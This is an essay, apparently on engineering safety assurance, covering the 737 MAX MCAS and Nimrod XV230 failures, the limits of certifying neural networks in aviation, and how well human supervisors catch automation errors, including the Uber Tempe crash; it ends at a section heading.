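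After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms and told crews to follow the existing procedure. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reported that US authorities had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could respond successfully within 10 seconds. This allowed more time than four seconds, but the fleet's safety still depended on a guess about how pilots would respond. The Ethiopian crash came four months after the order.

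### What the United States changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. In its summary of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands first among the safety issues. The redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event, which leaves less for the crew to correct. Pilots must also train for MCAS failures in a simulator, so they know what they are expected to do.

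Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates certain critical approvals to a manufacturer's employees, it must check the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The act also forbids managers to interfere with employees acting for the FAA. These provisions make it much harder for an assumption like the four-second one to escape the FAA's notice, although the FAA still needs enough experts to judge whether such an assumption is realistic.

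### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol and surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to lead an independent inquiry and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

According to the findings summarised in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the fire most likely started when fuel overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire. It started in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, so better training would not have helped them.

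The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, the contractor responsible for the design, prepared the case for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

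BAE's analysts listed a fire around the hot pipe as hazard H73, but they left it "open", meaning they had not shown it was under control, and "unclassified", meaning they had not rated the risk. Extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* show that BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly.

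The project team and QinetiQ could have discovered the problem by reading BAE's reports carefully, but the review found that neither did so before signing off the work. The project team relied on BAE because BAE knew the aircraft, and could feel reassured by having an independent adviser. QinetiQ had never clarified what its role required. BAE could leave difficult hazards as "further work" for its customer. The project team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable, on a basis the review considered seriously inadequate.

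Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, which also gave all three organisations a reason not to worry much. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that the widespread belief that the aircraft was safe turned the safety case into a documentation exercise. An unfinished analysis looks like a paperwork problem when everybody already believes the aircraft is safe, but the squadrons flying it were relying on that paperwork.

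Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's decision to accept 80 of the review's 84 recommendations in a statement titled *Nimrod Review*. The accepted recommendations included the system of named duty holders that UK defence now uses.

### An assumption that nobody owns

In both cases, one organisation's safety argument depended on something outside its control. Boeing needed airline crews to respond quickly. BAE needed its customer to resolve the open hazards, and the project team needed BAE to have assessed them properly. Each of these assumptions in effect gave somebody else a safety duty that they hadn't accepted and, in the airlines' case, didn't know existed.

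Aviation handles some assumptions much better than this. If a design assumes that someone will check a hidden backup, for example, that check can become a mandatory maintenance task for the airline. But the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS in four seconds never became anyone's task. Engineers have to verify requirements but not assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing recorded such assumptions separately from its main requirements database, with no obvious way to ensure they stayed valid as the design changed.

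The problem is partly timing. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that the organisations that certify products, certify people and operate aircraft are often separate and uncoordinated, and may do their work decades apart. It recommends that each one record the information that later users will need for safety. Such records would have helped with MCAS but would not have been enough for the Nimrod, since BAE did record H73 as open. Somebody with the time and expertise to close it also had to accept that job.

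### Was the real problem incompetence or money?

A simpler explanation is that people did their jobs badly or put profits first, so any division of responsibility would have failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS, and that Boeing cited the function's success on a military tanker despite important differences. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Stumo (2020), whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, told the Senate that Boeing took MCAS out of the manual to avoid simulator training.

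Some people at Boeing also had reason to doubt the four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.) If Boeing had been candid, the evaluators might well have caught the problem.

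But dishonesty doesn't explain the four-second figure itself. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and it used them for all its models. An honest and competent manufacturer could have made the same assumptions, and the airlines would still have had no say in them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA look for similar problems in every other type of airliner certified in the United States. However, most Boeing models have used these assumptions without an accident record like the MAX's. An unowned assumption seems to cause accidents only when combined with a dangerous design, such as software that can repeatedly push the nose down because of one bad sensor.

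Incompetence is a better explanation for the loss of the Nimrod. The three organisations had roles on paper, and the Nimrod Review severely criticised how they performed them. Its chapter on 1998 to 2006 also describes shrinking resources, growing demands and warnings that management did not sufficiently heed.

McCormick, Graydon and colleagues argue in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that a hazard analysis can only find dangers that the analysts can imagine. Their deliberately far-fetched example is an analyst who sees a leaky fuel coupling near a hot cross-feed duct and doesn't think of fire. BAE's analysts did think of fire, but they left the work unfinished, and the arrangement allowed each of the three organisations to believe that another had dealt with the hazard.

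Commercial pressure and poor allocation also make each other worse. A manager who is short of time or money will find it easiest to cut work that nobody else is expecting. Boeing could delete the description of MCAS from the manual without asking the people who would have to train pilots to deal with it. If Boeing had needed their agreement, it would at least have had to explain why it wanted the description removed.

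## What can technical certification no longer show about a learned component?

Boeing and BAE Systems each left out evidence that ordinary engineering could have supplied. Boeing could have timed airline crews with all the alarms going off, and BAE could have finished analysing hazard H73. Engineers can carry out every step of the conventional process on a trained neural network and still lack evidence they need, because the process assumes that people wrote down what the software should do and how it should do it. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the challenge as that of assuring systems that gain their abilities by learning.

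An FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each with its own neural network that estimates from the images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the estimates, and the autopilot steers. Losing the steering, or steering the wrong way, could destroy the aircraft, so both failures count as catastrophic.

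The network is tiny. It receives a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels and has roughly 2,300 adjustable numbers, most of them "weights" that set how strongly one unit affects another. It learned from 179,327 flight-simulator images of the same runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud.

### The conventional chain of evidence

Engineers usually develop airborne software under an industry standard called DO-178C. They begin with high-level requirements, such as "the system shall switch itself off if its two sensors disagree by more than five degrees". They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. Reviewers then trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

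Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. The amount of checking depends on the design assurance level, which ranges from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to D for minor effects and E for none.

This process gives engineers good reason to believe that the software does what they asked and does little else. It doesn't produce a failure rate, and it can't correct bad requirements. MCAS showed how dangerous even simple, readable logic can be.

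### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Paul and colleagues could write a high-level requirement that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline. But a conventional low-level requirement would have to specify how to find a runway in 128 grey pixels, which is what the developer wanted the network to learn. They instead required the training data to include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions. This covers only variations that somebody has thought of. If nobody thought of low sun on wet paint, the data could meet the requirement without including any examples of it.

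The design and code don't fill in the missing detail. Engineers choose the number of layers and units, but this structure contains no information about runways. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and engineers can trace and test it in the usual way. But the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the weights. People cannot interpret these numbers, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, so there is no useful way to trace a requirement to them. For example, engineers can't identify which weights deal with a faded centreline.

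Tracing backwards from the code is just as important, because it can reveal functions that nobody asked for. Paul and colleagues wanted to show that any part of the network the requirements did not call for would do no unacceptable harm. Since they could not separate the network into parts, they instead require engineers to list every way the component could fail dangerously and deal with each one. This list has to make up for the missing trace, though they concede that it is hard to prove complete.

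Test coverage also becomes uninformative. Full coverage of conventional code shows that the tests have reached the parts that run only in unusual circumstances. But every input image exercises all the units in a neural network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they have specified. Most software has such a gap, but developers tend to use machine learning where it is especially wide. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of specifying that there is a car in an image. People can recognise a car, but they can't write a complete rule for doing so in terms of pixels.

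Developers fill the gap with training images, each labelled with the answer the component should give. Together these examples form part of the specification, so if a labeller draws a box in the wrong place, that part of the specification is wrong. The people who collect and label the images are therefore doing some of the work of requirements engineers, whether or not anyone has given them that responsibility.

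The runway network's labels came from a simulator that had the aircraft's exact position, so labelling mistakes are less of a worry. But the simulated images contain only one runway and one type of aircraft, and they don't specify what the network should do at an airport with different markings.

No dataset could close the gap completely. If each of the 128 pixels can take 256 shades, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, although very few of them look like a runway. The National Academies explain that safety depends on a form of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples produces an answer between their answers. Networks don't always behave this way, and they can learn the wrong lesson from the examples. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A runway network could similarly learn to follow the edge of the grass, which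 would work well except on runways with a wide paved shoulder.

Paul and colleagues' results show how strongly the choice of data affects behaviour. The table gives the mean squared error of three versions of the network under different lighting. This measure combines position and angle errors, so it does not convert into metres.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
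| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on morning images had an error about 45 times as large at night. Training on all conditions helped a lot, but the error at night was still four to six times the error in other conditions. These figures are averages, so 15.7 could mean a moderate error in every image or a huge error in a few, and only the second would be likely to take an aircraft off the pavement.

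### How much testing would be enough?

Mathematical proof can replace some testing. The runway network's creators kept it small so that they could analyse it with the verification tool Marabou. This kind of tool can prove, for instance, that slightly brightening some pixels never moves the estimate by more than a set amount. The National Academies say that such methods cover narrow classes of change and don't scale to large networks. Better tools may well solve the scaling problem, but proving that the network is right about wet runways would still require a mathematical definition of how a wet runway looks. Without one, engineers have to rely on testing.

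The amount of testing follows from a short calculation. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and hours are independent of one another. Its chance of getting through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

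Testers therefore need about three billion hours without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a billion per hour. The next table applies the same formula to the other classes of failure, again using the imaginary fleet of 1,000 airliners, which together fly 3 million hours a year.

| Class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours |
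| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

One failure during testing would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would in principle restart the count, because the earlier testing was on different weights.

The runway system works once per flight, so it makes more sense to count landings than flight hours. If flights average three hours, the limit is three in a billion per landing, and testers would need about a billion successful landings. The researchers had 26,396 test images. Even if the network had been right about all of them, and each had been an independent sample, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 1 in 8,800 per image. Many of the images are nearly the same, because the simulator took one per second. A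 simulator could probably run a billion landings, but the results would be evidence about simulated runways.

Nobody tests conventional software for three billion hours either, but it doesn't need such a test, because requirements, tracing and coverage provide a different sort of evidence. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a neural network, so certification has to rely far more on testing.

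Redundancy could also reduce the testing needed, but only if the networks fail independently. If a disaster required all three runway networks to be wrong in the same hour, and each was wrong independently once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate would be one in a billion. Testers could check each network in about 3,000 hours. But networks trained on the same images are likely to fail under the same conditions, so their failures would not be independent. Paul and colleagues propose an alert when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If low sun causes the same error in all three networks, their estimates will agree and there will be no alert.

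### The stages of learning assurance

Learning assurance is an attempt to replace some of the lost evidence by controlling how developers produce a trained component. One detailed method is Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and then stop learning. It has six stages, which would apply to the runway system roughly as follows:

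1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the aircraft's safety requirements the component has to meet, such as estimating position well enough to stay on the runway. They do this without assuming any particular kind of machine learning.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into something measurable, perhaps a maximum error in metres for each type of weather.
3. **Data management.** They define what the data must contain, then collect the data and check that it meets the definition.
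4. **Model learning.** The developer trains the network and tests it, changing the design or data if necessary.
5. **Model verification.** Engineers check the finished network against the requirements from stage 2.
6. **Deployment.** They build the network into the wider system and test the combination.

Every stage ends with a written argument for the safety case, including its assumptions and uncertainties. Work can also return to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the network performs poorly at night, the developer may need more night images, or the engineers may have to reconsider the requirement.

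The semantic gap causes most trouble at the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. One resulting requirement is that any box the network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Engineers can measure that easily, but a network that drew no boxes at all would also meet the requirement. Engineers therefore need further requirements about missed pedestrians, and then have to show that the whole set captures what "identify" was supposed to mean.

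AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are the right ones, and somebody outside the process has to justify that assumption. These requirements may depend on people. Hawkins and colleagues sensibly tell engineers to consider whether a human will provide oversight or a fallback, and to reflect this in the component's requirements. They also warn about people trusting automation too much. But unless somebody in operations has agreed to provide that person and checked that the job is possible, engineers can still make the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots.

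### The W-shaped process and ARP6983/ED-324

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right side runs back up through the tests, each of which checks the requirements at the same level. The W-shaped process, which European regulators also use in their guidance, joins two Vs. In the first V, the developer sets requirements for the data and model, trains the network and verifies it. In the second, engineers implement the trained network on the aircraft's hardware and software and test it again.

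They need the second V because the network that passed its tests differs slightly from the one that flies. Networks are trained on powerful computers, but an aircraft's processor may need changes such as weights with fewer digits. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what the implementation must preserve from the trained model. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) treats this preservation as a concern for the software that translates a network for a specialised chip. The image processing must be preserved too. A program shrinks the runway network's pictures by dividing each frame into boxes and averaging the 16 brightest pixels in each one. If the aircraft did this differently, the earlier test results might no longer hold. Engineers have a good chance of solving these problems because they can compare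 the implementation against an exact model, which they don't have for a runway.

The first V has attracted more criticism. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports the complaint that engineers can check some of the European learning-assurance objectives only by experiment and cannot check others at all. One objective requires a measurable bound on how much worse the network will perform on new inputs. Statistical theory can provide such bounds, but typically only if the new inputs come from the same mixture of conditions as the test data.

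The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 that is turning these ideas into a standard, to be called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The standard treats a trained model and the processing around it as one "machine learning constituent", with its own requirements, data management, training and verification. Ordinary standards still apply to the rest of the software and hardware.

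The standard is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, gave a target of June 2026 after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will also cover only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards, and it will leave out human factors and information security. More importantly, engineers won't be able to use it above design assurance level C, which generally corresponds to major failures. The standard would therefore not apply to the runway system, which is level A. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

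Certification looks much more achievable at lower levels. The FAA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins had to describe the network, its training data and its operational design domain, and provide test results. The network is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

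Bezzecchi and colleagues say that even for these less critical systems, the FAA is worried about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process and wants more evaluation of the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to measure properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This seems right in that a careful process can still produce a poor network. But the measurements are only as good as the test data, so the problem of deciding what the data should contain remains.

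### From a model's errors to an aircraft's risk

A network that is right 99% of the time may be excellent or useless, depending on what happens in the other 1%. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, tries to connect a model's accuracy to system safety by deriving the error rate allowed for a single image from the safety limit for an aircraft function.

The example is an emergency braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the crew. Failing to warn is classed as a minor failure because the pilot should already be looking for the signs, so the limit on its probability is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign, assuming an average flight encounters two signs. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms it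 if the network detects it in enough of them.

The allowed error per image depends heavily on whether the network's misses are independent. Suppose the rule requires six detections in 12 images to confirm a sign. If the misses were independent, the network could miss about 12% of images and still fail to confirm only 2 signs in 10,000. If it instead missed all 12 images of a sign whenever it missed any, for example because the sign was dirty, it could miss only 0.02% of images for the same result. Images of the same sign in the same light are probably closer to the second case.

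The design also assumes that the pilot will react within three seconds. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, can decelerate at 6 m/s², and must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres. Reacting and stopping take about 66 metres, which leaves the network 1.2 seconds to find the sign. If the pilot took four seconds to react, the network would have only about 0.2 seconds. Those responsible for pilot training therefore have an interest in the network's time limit, even though it might look like a detail of the image processing.

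Pai also defines the failure probability of a trained network in a way that makes the role of operations clear:

P(failure) = the sum, over all inputs the network gets wrong, of the probability of meeting each input

A network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. It does not fail randomly as a worn valve does, so its failure rate is how often it receives images that it gets wrong. Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous error in 1 in 10,000 landings by day and 5 in 10,000 at night. An airline that makes 10% of its landings at night would have an overall rate of 1.4 in 10,000. If the airline moved to 50%, the rate would rise to 3 in 10,000, although the network had not changed since the regulator approved it.

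### What engineering passes to operations

An FAA research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, evaluates current methods of checking these systems and concludes that assurance and certification need significant advances. It recommends new standards for AI and more research on real-time monitoring and the interaction between people and AI. The project behind the report ended in September 2024, but a July 2026 study by Paul and colleagues lists similar unsolved problems, including how to assign a failure probability to a model and how to test whether a dataset is representative.

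For a function as critical as runway steering, the unproven claims, and the work they create for the organisation running the aircraft, are roughly these:

| What engineers cannot prove | What they can provide | What operations has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The network is right in conditions missing from the data | Test results for stated conditions | Keep the system within those limits |
| Service will bring the same mixture of conditions as the tests | An error rate for an assumed mixture | Monitor the actual conditions and errors |
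| The system will recognise every unsuitable input | A filter or monitor that makes some mistakes | Watch for conditions that it misses |
| The system will catch every plausible but wrong answer | Comparison with other sensors | Supervise, and take over in time |

Limits are the most familiar of these, since crews already follow a flight manual. But a trained component's limits are much harder to write down than an airspeed limit, which is a number on a dial. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often give the range of each condition but find it almost impossible to define in advance how conditions such as weather and landing speed interact. They propose deriving the operational design domain from recorded data. Their method counts a new set of conditions as inside the domain if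 it is close enough to recorded acceptable ones, and adjusts the boundary until all the known unacceptable ones fall outside. This would capture combinations that an expert might miss, but it can use only the conditions that somebody measured. If worn paint confuses the network and nobody recorded the state of the paint, the boundary will not account for it.

Somebody also has to know when the system has crossed a limit. The National Academies point out that a device for detecting this may itself depend on machine vision, and will then make mistakes too. Even within the approved limits on weather and lighting, a runway may have construction equipment beside it that appeared in no training image. A network can fail to detect that an object is new if training never required it to learn the difference. Paul and colleagues put a filter in front of each runway network to block unsuitable images,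 but they list the definition of "unsuitable" among their open questions.

The filter cannot catch an image that looks normal but still produces the wrong answer. Paul and colleagues accept that this can always happen and rely on the flight management computer, which compares the three estimates and announces a failure if they all disagree for long enough. In one version of the system, a pilot can then override the autopilot while the aircraft is already rolling down the runway, but the other version has no human supervisor.

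## Can human supervisors catch what certification misses?

Many plans for learning-enabled systems, like the version of the runway system with a pilot, rely on a supervisor to catch the errors that engineers cannot rule out. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how many of those errors the supervisor would miss.

### How many errors can a supervisor miss?

Suppose a learned function makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and every error that nobody catches causes a catastrophe. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. The share of errors that can go uncaught is therefore:

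10⁻⁹ (limit per hour) ÷ 10⁻⁴ (errors per hour) = 10⁻⁵

The supervisor and any other safeguards can together miss only one error in 100,000. The demand is much lower if the consequences are less serious:

| Effect of an uncaught error | Limit per flight hour | Errors that can go uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

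Published estimates of human error are mostly far above the last figure. HEART, a method that safety analysts in the nuclear and other industries have used since the 1980s, starts from about 1 error in 50 for a routine task that a practised person does quickly, and about 1 in 2,500 for a familiar task that a highly trained person does with time to correct mistakes. Its lowest figure, 1 in 50,000, is for someone responding to a command while an automated system correctly interprets the situation for them. A supervisor who has to notice when the automated system is wrong has nearly the opposite task.

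US authorities reportedly expected 737 MAX crews to respond successfully to 99 out of 100 MCAS failures. Supervisors who caught errors at that rate would be adequate for the major failures in the table, but they would miss 1,000 times the acceptable number of catastrophic ones.

Other safeguards can reduce the number of errors the supervisor has to catch. If an automatic monitor caught 999 of every 1,000 errors and the supervisor missed 1 in 100 of the rest, 1 in 100,000 errors would get past both.

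Showing that a supervisor met the 1 in 100,000 limit would also be very hard. By the same statistics that apply to testing a component, supervisors would have to catch about 300,000 errors in a row. At one error per 10,000 hours, collecting those errors in service would take three billion hours, as long as testing the component without a supervisor. A simulator could produce errors much faster, but people who see an error every few minutes probably watch more closely than a pilot who flies 800 hours a year and would see one about every 12 years.

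### Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

As with a part and its backup, the calculation is valid only if the supervisor's misses are independent of the component's errors. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply component failure probabilities together, get a tiny number and ignore the risk.

The same conditions often affect both the supervisor and the component. Suppose low sun causes 1 in 100 of the component's errors and also dazzles the supervisor, who misses half of those errors. Even if the supervisor catches all the other errors, 1 in 200 gets through, which is 500 times the limit of 1 in 100,000.

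The supervisor's attention also depends on how well the machine has been working. The NTSB, reviewing research for its report on a fatal Uber crash, concluded that people are worse at detecting failures when automation rarely fails. It calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency". If engineers made a component ten times as reliable, and the supervisor then missed ten times the share of its errors, the accident rate would not change.

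Trust can have a similar effect when people have plenty of time. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that when an AI tool leaves an important finding out of a medical report, a doctor who trusts the tool is unlikely to find it independently. The prediction rests on earlier studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when it is wrong.

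### How well do people watch a machine that usually works?

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A 1951 American report on air traffic control reached a similar conclusion, and people have quoted it ever since as evidence that humans are bad at monitoring. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the report was about passive monitoring. A pilot who is flying the aircraft also monitors it, and often does it well. The distinction matters because a company can redesign a passive job but can do little about the limits of human attention.

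*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents that carried out tasks for them. Some tasks contained a silent defect, one that caused no visible failure. When such a task came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if the pattern is real, a single success was enough to undo most of the extra care participants took after a failure.

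Participants in the study often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this. An operator therefore can't rely on supervisors to report that they have stopped paying attention. Participants who found defects tended to spend longer on the task and pause more, which a person reviewing an agent's work can do but a driver often can't.

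Supervision can fail even without lapses in human attention. Neogi and colleagues describe how Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day's work at a drone delivery service, with five electric aircraft making 60 flights. One aircraft had a deteriorating battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when those involved checked on one another. None of the arrangements detected the problem perfectly, and when the workload rose, checks were delayed until they were too late to help. The simulation used a computational model instead of real people, so boredom cannot explain the result.

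### How long does it take to take over?

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves under some conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first conscious use of the steering or brakes.

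An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which the review summarises, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports on real cars from four manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, so results from simulators may not transfer well to the road.

Drivers also take longer to take over in heavy traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The standard deviation in heavy traffic was 1.17 seconds. If those times followed a bell curve, the car would have to give about 8.5 seconds' warning for all but 1 in 100,000 drivers to respond in time. Actual takeover times have a longer tail of slow responses than a bell curve, so the warning would have to be longer. This is a rough extrapolation, as no experiment has enough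 drivers to measure the slowest 1 in 100,000.

Liang and colleagues' review found that drivers take over better when a warning gives them some time to spare, but worse when it is unnecessarily long. They may take an early request for a false alarm, for instance. The review suggests that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. That seems sensible, although the prediction could also be wrong.

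These experiments also give the driver a clear signal to act. With ordinary driver assistance, which controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road, the driver often has to notice the problem first. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 of them closely. They left out cases in which the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

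In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, so many were clearly paying attention. But in 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision (assuming neither vehicle changed speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

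The danger therefore doesn't end as soon as a driver takes over. This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, because a car takes time to slow down whoever is braking. The data also contain only takeovers, so we can't tell from them how often a driver should have intervened and didn't.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber was both the developer and the operator. It had installed its own automated driving system in a Volvo XC90 and was testing the car on public roads. The supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

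| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It switched to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It switched back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and held back emergency braking |
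| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. These were ordinary design decisions rather than something a network had learned. Yet Uber's training course taught supervisors to look out for jaywalkers, so the people running the tests knew about a hazard that the company's engineers had left out of the software.

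Uber had weakened or removed several other safeguards:

- When its system detected an emergency, it waited for one second before braking hard, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It did not alert the supervisor at the start of that second. If full braking would no longer prevent the collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. In a later simulation by Volvo, the standard equipment avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the others. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.)
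- Uber had originally put two people in each car. About five months before the crash it reduced this to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining person had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road.

These decisions left more of the work to Vasquez. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Many average takeover times in experiments fall within that range, so even a good supervisor might have been too late.

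Uber's test division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job alongside his other work and had no experience in safety management. Supervisors' managers rarely watched the inward-facing camera recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone policy, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore had evidence that supervisors were getting distracted, but treated the distraction mainly as individual misconduct.

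When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's safety systems on and installed cameras that immediately alerted a distracted supervisor. It had also stopped holding back emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had been relying on supervisors to compensate for engineering problems that it was able to fix within months.

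### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

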